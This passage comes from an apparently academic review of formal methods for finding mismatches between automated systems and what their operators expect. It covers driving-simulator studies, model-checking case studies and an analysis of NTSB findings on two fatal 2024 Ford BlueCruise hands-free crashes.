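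They put 48 drivers, all with some knowledge of driving automation, in a moving simulator with a display projected onto the view ahead. One group had no extra information. Another saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver met six failures, three with visible hazards and three with hazards that were hidden at first. In a failure, the hazard had no box around it, the planned path ran straight through it, or both.

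| Compared with no extra display | Awareness of the situation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 | No significant change |
| Planned path | No significant change | +15.5 |
| Both | No significant change | +20.8 |

Awareness scores averaged 5.2 and went up to 7, while trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes did better than might be expected, given that a failure appears only as a missing box. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, pilots overlooked missing symbols. Drivers may notice a missing box more easily because they can see the pedestrian where the box should be.

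Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed, but the displays had no significant effect on takeover success (p = 0.2). Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, which was associated with successful takeovers. In their statistical model, this indirect effect is significant for all three displays. But adding the direct effect gives a total effect of 0.44 for the display of detected objects, about zero for the planned path and 0.19 for the display showing both. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so success may have raised the ratings rather than awareness leading to success. With 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

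The planned path is the least convincing of the three displays. It raised trust in a system that was failing, with no detectable gain in takeovers. Driving at night had a far larger effect than any display, cutting the odds of success to about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds and the time to spare by 0.6 seconds. The paper's discussion describes night drivers as more aware, but its results show they were less aware.

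### On the road and in the simulator

Very little of this evidence comes from real roads.

| Setting | What researchers did there |
|---|---|
| Public roads | Collected data with CW-Net and a safety operator around Las Vegas (Tomov) |
| Private track | Tested whether explanations help a safety driver predict the car (Kenny and colleagues) |
| Driving simulator | Studied silent-failure displays (Wang and colleagues), emotional reactions, gaze and readiness to take over |
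| Online | Tested predictions with CW-Net (Kenny and colleagues) and AutoPreview (Shen and colleagues) |

The difference matters most for monitors and warnings, because a simulator changes how often things go wrong. Wang and colleagues' drivers practised one failure beforehand and then met six more in about half an hour, so they had good reason to watch closely. An owner who has had no trouble for months is likely to respond more slowly, and a monitor tuned on drivers in the simulator would start from the wrong probabilities.

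Road tests are hard to arrange for the same reason. If drivers miss six dropouts in 1,000 hours, researchers need about 5,000 hours of driving to observe 30 cases. A manufacturer could quickly collect that many cases from customers' cars by running the monitor with its warnings turned off and asking drivers, shortly after a dropout, whether they thought the car was still steering.

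## Where the methods have worked and where they have not

Formal comparison is worth doing if it finds problems that experienced engineers overlook and operators then run into, and if it can handle systems as large as the ones people use. A harder test is whether it would have exposed anything that contributed to the deaths in two 2024 crashes involving Ford's hands-free driving system.

### Problems that experts missed

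Much of the published evidence comes from rediscovering known problems. Model checkers found the MD-88's lost altitude capture, the A320's unexpected climb and the Therac-25's wrong beam after people had reported them. This shows that model checking can find a real problem when the model includes the right details. But the analysts already knew which details mattered, which someone working on a new autopilot wouldn't.

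Rushby's work on the MD-88 contains a better test of these methods, almost by accident. Rushby's search found a flaw in the repair published by Leveson and Palmer, specialists who had studied the incident closely.

In industry, Cofer, Whalen and Miller corrected 98 errors in early aviation design models. Engineers might have found many of these later through ordinary testing, so 98 doesn't measure how many they would otherwise have missed. A fairer trial would give two teams the same design and the same number of hours, but only one team a model checker, and compare the errors they found.

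Exhaustive search has a clearer advantage where the checks are simple but numerous. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison analysed a syringe pump whose interface has 54 states. They checked how a user could get from each state to every other, a total of 2,862 pairs (54 × 53), which would be tedious to try by hand. Campos and Harrison also analysed the air-conditioning panel of a Toyota Corolla. Such checks need no expectation model, so they can't reveal what a nurse or driver wrongly believes. They do need an accurate system model, because a permissive one may include a path between two states that doesn't exist on the real device.

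A person has to guide a theorem prover through a proof, so Bolton and colleagues consider the technique less likely to reveal problems that the analyst didn't anticipate.

### Whether people make the predicted errors

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais tested their predictions on ten pilots. Eight missed the first conflict, which is good evidence that it was real, but with so few pilots the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Three handled the second conflict incorrectly, so the true error rate there could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

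Testing only the predicted conflicts also doesn't show how many errors a method misses. Suppose that a method flags 10 of a car's 40 mode changes, and that drivers misunderstand each flagged change 30 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If every change happens once, drivers make on average 10 × 0.30 = 3 errors on flagged changes and 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 on the rest, so the flagged changes account for two-thirds of the errors. An experiment limited to those changes would measure the 30 per cent error rate but miss the other third of the errors.

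Horiguchi's group in Kyoto came closer to a complete test by comparing drivers' errors across a cruise control's modes and then reducing those errors with a redesign. But their experiments support an index of how similar two modes are, not an exhaustive search for mismatches.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain why predictions about people are hard to get right. Verifying a human-machine system requires models of the machine, its surroundings and the human. Engineers design the machine, and people who know the application can describe the surroundings, but the human model has to cover psychology, neurology and social behaviour, which are difficult to formalise. Researchers therefore add hidden states such as workload, trust, boredom and complacency, which Wang and Pinto call useful for engineering but hard to define precisely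 or measure directly.

This limits what an expectation model can predict. It can represent a driver who believes that the car will brake, but whether she still checks the road may depend on how bored she is. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do, and a driver supervising a car on an empty motorway has little to do.

### Models of realistic size

The published models of mode confusion are mostly tiny. Rushby's models of the MD-88 had at most 14 states and took a quarter of a second to search. The Therac-25 model had 110 states. But Carr and colleagues' model of three cars had 187,522 states and took nearly an hour and a half.

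Small examples don't mean that real mode logic is too big for these methods. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the two crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes Ford's BlueCruise in enough detail to roughly estimate the size of its mode logic. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for approved highways and a hands-required mode for most other roads with lane lines.

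| Part of the model | Values |
|---|---|
| Mode: off, standby, hands-required or hands-free | 4 |
| Speed: up to 65 mph, 65 to 80, or above 80 | 3 |
| Emergency braking on or off; speed-limit function on or off | 4 |
| Approved road, visible lane lines, work zone, stationary vehicle ahead, hands on the wheel (each yes or no) | 32 |
| Warnings so far to a driver who is looking away | About 6 |

Multiplying these gives 9,216 combinations, which a model checker can search easily. The real software has far more variables, but most of them don't affect the mode.

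Time is harder to represent. BlueCruise uses a camera to monitor the driver's eyes, and in the crashed cars it warned a driver who looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, now has a stricter standard for top ratings. The car must detect when glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road restarts the count.

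An analyst might want to know how badly a driver could fail the stricter standard without a warning from the Ford. The obvious model records where she was looking in each fifth of a second over the last 30 seconds, which allows 2¹⁵⁰ histories, too many for a program to list. But one bad period is enough to show the problem, so the analyst can let the program start a single 30-second window at any moment and count her time looking away only within it. The model then needs 151 values for the time elapsed, 52 for the time she has spent looking away and 26 for the car's timer, or about 204,000 combinations.

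In one counterexample, a driver repeatedly looks away for 4.8 seconds and then looks up for 0.2 seconds. The car never warns her, even though she is looking away for 28.8 of every 30 seconds.

Including human error also enlarges a model quickly. If a procedure has 20 actions and each can go wrong in four ways, there are 80 ways to make one error, 3,040 ways to make two and 72,960 ways to make three. An analyst who uses Bolton's technique of inserting errors into a task model therefore has to limit how many errors the operator can make in one run.

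Bolton and colleagues conclude that formal verification doesn't scale as well as simulation. This limit matters most when the model must include the vehicle's continuous movement, or several people and machines at once. For a model of a car's buttons, modes and warnings, computing power looks like a smaller obstacle than getting the information needed to build it.

Aviation companies have solved part of that problem by generating code from the design models they check. Outsiders have done most of the car studies. Byrnes and Sturton worked from a published standard, Alotaibi from open-source code and Horiguchi's group from a simulated cruise control. Carmakers may well run similar checks privately, since they have the software and a commercial reason to keep the results to themselves.

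### Two crashes in hands-free mode

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a stopped car and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

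The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to a driver who was probably looking at his navigation screen. In Philadelphia it blamed a driver who was drunk and probably using her phone. It cited overreliance on the automation in both crashes and also criticised several of Ford's design choices. The table shows which findings a formal comparison could have exposed.

| NTSB finding | Could a formal comparison expose it? | Part in the crashes |
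|---|---|---|
| Above 65 mph, cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, and the manual does not mention this | Yes | Both cars were above 65 mph |
| The car can exceed the speed limit in hands-free mode | Yes | Contributed in Philadelphia |
| Hands-free mode stays available in work zones with reduced limits | Yes | Philadelphia |
| The driver can switch off emergency braking and stay in hands-free mode | Yes | None, as it was on in both cars |
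| A 0.2-second look at the road restarts the distraction timer | Yes, if the model includes time | May have mattered in San Antonio |
| The camera cannot tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it | Only if the analyst models the two separately | Probably Philadelphia |
| Emergency braking may not recognise a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed | Only as something that may or may not happen | Both |
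| Alcohol, distraction and overreliance | No | Distraction and overreliance in both; the Ford driver's alcohol in Philadelphia and possibly the Honda driver's in San Antonio |

### The limit that the manual left out

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. (This is the NTSB's figure, which I prefer to Jacobs's 62 mph because the NTSB discussed the system with Ford's staff.) Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver can take her hands off the wheel even though the cruise control won't slow down for a stopped car.

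The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system, but doesn't give the 65 mph limit. It states that emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but cautions that darkness may reduce performance. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect this generation of emergency braking to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

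An analyst could have found this mismatch with the method Rushby proposed for checking manuals. The expectation model describes a driver who has read the manual and expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle, at least on most nights. In the system model, cruise control does not brake for stopped vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph, and emergency braking may or may not act. In the counterexample, the driver engages hands-free mode at 70 mph and a stopped vehicle appears ahead.

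The search would have exposed the missing sentence in the manual and the overlap with hands-free mode. Ford's engineers would have learned nothing new about the car, since they had deliberately chosen the limit to avoid needless braking. An easy fix in principle is to cap hands-free driving at 65 mph, though many drivers would dislike that on a road with a limit of 70.

A new US rule will partly close the gap between what drivers expect of automatic emergency braking and what it does. From September 2029, the system on most new cars must prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph it only has to activate, so a driver who expects the car to stop in time at 70 mph may still be wrong.

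It is much less clear that a better manual would have saved anyone. The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver's experience with his car wasn't a factor, because he had bought it new, had driven it for more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand the system when he talked to Ford. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had flown for years with wrong beliefs about rare situations, and the manual would not have taught this driver about the 65 mph limit. The NTSB later stated that unfamiliarity played no part in either crash, although it could not determine how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise.

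In the last 5 seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road for only 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the report and about 1 second according to another. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Even if he believed the car would brake, he can't have been waiting for it to do so if he hadn't yet noticed the Honda. That belief might have made him more willing to study the navigation screen, but nobody can establish that now.

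The belief would be dangerous for an attentive driver too. The Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 1 g needs about 350 feet to stop. So a driver who saw the Honda immediately could wait almost 9 seconds for the car to slow down before it was too late to stop. Victor and colleagues, whom the NTSB cites, found that drivers can see a hazard ahead and still expect the automation to deal with it.

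### Speeds and settings that combine badly

Ford's speed-limit function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. The driver can allow it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, and can use BlueCruise without it. A reviewer could state the requirement as

G(hands-free → speed ≤ limit)

and a search would return two ways to violate it, with the function off or with its tolerance set above zero. This is the same sort of rule as in the dispute over Tesla's speed offset. The hard part is deciding that the rule should apply, since Ford had intended drivers to choose their own speed.

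In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB inferred that the function was off because the car was travelling at 71 to 72 mph. The posted limit was 45 mph, so the function should have kept the car to 65 mph or below if the camera had read the work-zone signs. If the camera missed them, the function would have used the normal limit of 55 mph still in the car's map and allowed 75 mph. The car recorded neither the function's status nor the limit it had detected. The NTSB thought the signs were clear enough for the camera to read, so its inference is probably right, but a model that lets the camera miss a sign would allow for both explanations.

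Simply requiring the function would have helped little. The stopped car was visible from at least 524 feet, a distance that takes 5.0 seconds to cover at 71 mph, 5.5 at 65 and 7.9 at 45. A driver who had allowed the full 20 mph tolerance would have been traveling at 65 mph and gained only half a second. At 45 mph, the approaching car would have been within the speed range where it had done well in tests with stopped vehicles. The NTSB therefore recommended that Ford also choose tolerances that suit the traffic, the road and what the car can detect.

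A search would also find that a driver can switch off emergency braking and then engage hands-free mode. This contributed to neither crash. The investigators found it by examining how the settings interact, which anyone with access to the car could have done beforehand. Two on/off settings have only four combinations, which a careful reader can check without a program. A program is useful when there are dozens of settings and when a software update changes some of them.

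The distraction timer is a better case for formal analysis, because its weakness comes from a sequence of events rather than any one setting. Even with a 5-second limit, the driver can look away for 96 per cent of the time. Fixing the timer might still not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, yet he was looking mostly at the navigation screen in the last 5 seconds.

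### What no mode diagram would have revealed

The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal standard of 0.08 for presuming impairment. Cannabis may have impaired her further. An analyst can represent such a driver by letting the modelled driver fail to respond at any moment, as Rushby used a "whoops" rule to model forgetting. The search will then find that the car can crash. This is true by definition of every system that depends on the driver to watch the road, so the result doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

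Her phone is a borderline case. The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last 5 seconds, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence. A photograph taken 2 seconds before the crash shows what looks like a phone in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. If the model has one variable for "looking forward", the analysis finds no mismatch between the system and the requirement. Finding it requires a second variable for what she is looking at, which an analyst would probably add only after thinking of the phone. The Therac-25 analysis had the same limitation until the researchers added the mode.

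Overreliance doesn't fit neatly into either group. The NTSB uses the word for a driver who fails to monitor the system properly or uses it in situations for which it isn't designed. Several beliefs could produce this behaviour. Javaux's account would predict one of them, the belief that a car that brakes for stopped traffic in town will do so at any speed. A formal comparison can find that error, but not the overreliance of a driver who knows about the limit and looks at a screen anyway because nothing has gone wrong in 11,000 miles.

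In a survey by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their partly automated cars as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. If design accounts for some of that difference, engineers can reduce overreliance. But finding out which features matter takes surveys and experiments, because the mode diagrams of two such cars might be very similar.

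### Ford's reply

A Ford spokesperson said the investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The company promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Jacobs reported that Ford had earlier told regulators in a submission that its safeguards worked as designed and that inattention or misuse caused most of the incidents.

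Ford is right that nothing was broken. The NTSB found no mechanical defects in either car, and it praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to approved highways and for monitoring drivers' eyes as well as their hands on the wheel. But Ford's reply, like the "performed as designed" reply that Woods and Sarter heard from cockpit designers, doesn't answer a criticism of the design.

Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that it had found no signs in customer feedback or its own research that BlueCruise had confused drivers since its launch. US regulators have received more than 2,000 reports from drivers about problems with the system. By Ford's count, as reported by Jacobs, about three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. Some of the rest may describe faults, and others may describe automation surprises. Comparing them with the output of an exhaustive search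 would be an easy way to test the search, since the drivers wrote their reports without knowing what it would predict.

The current system may also behave differently, since the crashed cars had version 1.0 of BlueCruise and Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, describes version 1.4 as the latest. An analyst would have to check whether the 65 mph limit and the 0.2-second reset are still there. The billion miles are evidence that people use the system a great deal, but establishing that it is safer than driving without it would require a comparison with similar cars on similar roads. The NTSB cites one such comparison, of Nissan and BMW models, in which partial automation did not reduce crashes more than features like emergency braking already had.

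### Would removing mode confusion prevent many accidents?

Hourizi and Johnson blamed cockpit problems on a "knowledge gap" and thought that clearing up the modes would leave the underlying problem in place. Bredereke and Lankenau answered that their definition of mode confusion already covers such gaps.

The two BlueCruise crashes mostly support the critics, because better mode displays would not have helped either driver see a stopped car. There is no sign that either driver was mistaken about the mode. In San Antonio, the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a warning on two occasions during a recorded part of the trip, and the driver put a hand on the wheel within 2 seconds each time. The Philadelphia driver told police that her car was in "auto drive", which is vague but not wrong.

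Bredereke and Lankenau's reply is sound as a matter of definition, and the missing speed limit in Ford's manual is a knowledge gap that a formal comparison can find. But widening the definition doesn't show that removing such gaps would prevent many accidents. Two crashes can't show that either, particularly as alcohol and distraction would be enough to explain most of what happened.

Mode problems can still be dangerous, as when Tarom Flight 381 stalled on its approach to Paris. The Wall Street Journal describes a possible case near Toledo, Ohio, in which a driver using BlueCruise tapped the brakes on his way to an exit ramp and, by his account, the truck accelerated. It hit a guardrail and rolled over. The incident resembles Degani's experience with his cruise control, but the cause could equally have been a fault or a mistake with the pedals. An analyst with access to the software could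 at least check whether any sequence of modes leads from a tap on the brakes to acceleration.

Hourizi and Johnson's doubt is therefore a good reason not to promise that removing mode confusion alone will reduce deaths. It is a weaker objection to the broader comparison of a system with what its operators expect, which also covers speed limits, warning timers and what the manual leaves out. The evidence for that comparison varies with where analysts apply it.

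| Setting | Strength of the evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit mode logic | Good for finding design flaws, with use in industry; moderate for predicting pilots' errors, from small simulator tests | Many examples start from incidents that people already knew about |
| Driver-assistance modes | Moderate, from analyses of a standard and simulator experiments in which a redesign reduced errors | Outsiders lack the software, and drivers' beliefs vary widely |
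| Handover to the driver | Weak for predicting whether drivers respond; better for checking the logic of timers and warnings | Attention, alcohol and trust matter as much as the rules |
| Learned driving behaviour | Weak for finding mismatches in advance; better for checking recorded drives against explicit rules | Nobody can specify exactly what the network should recognise |
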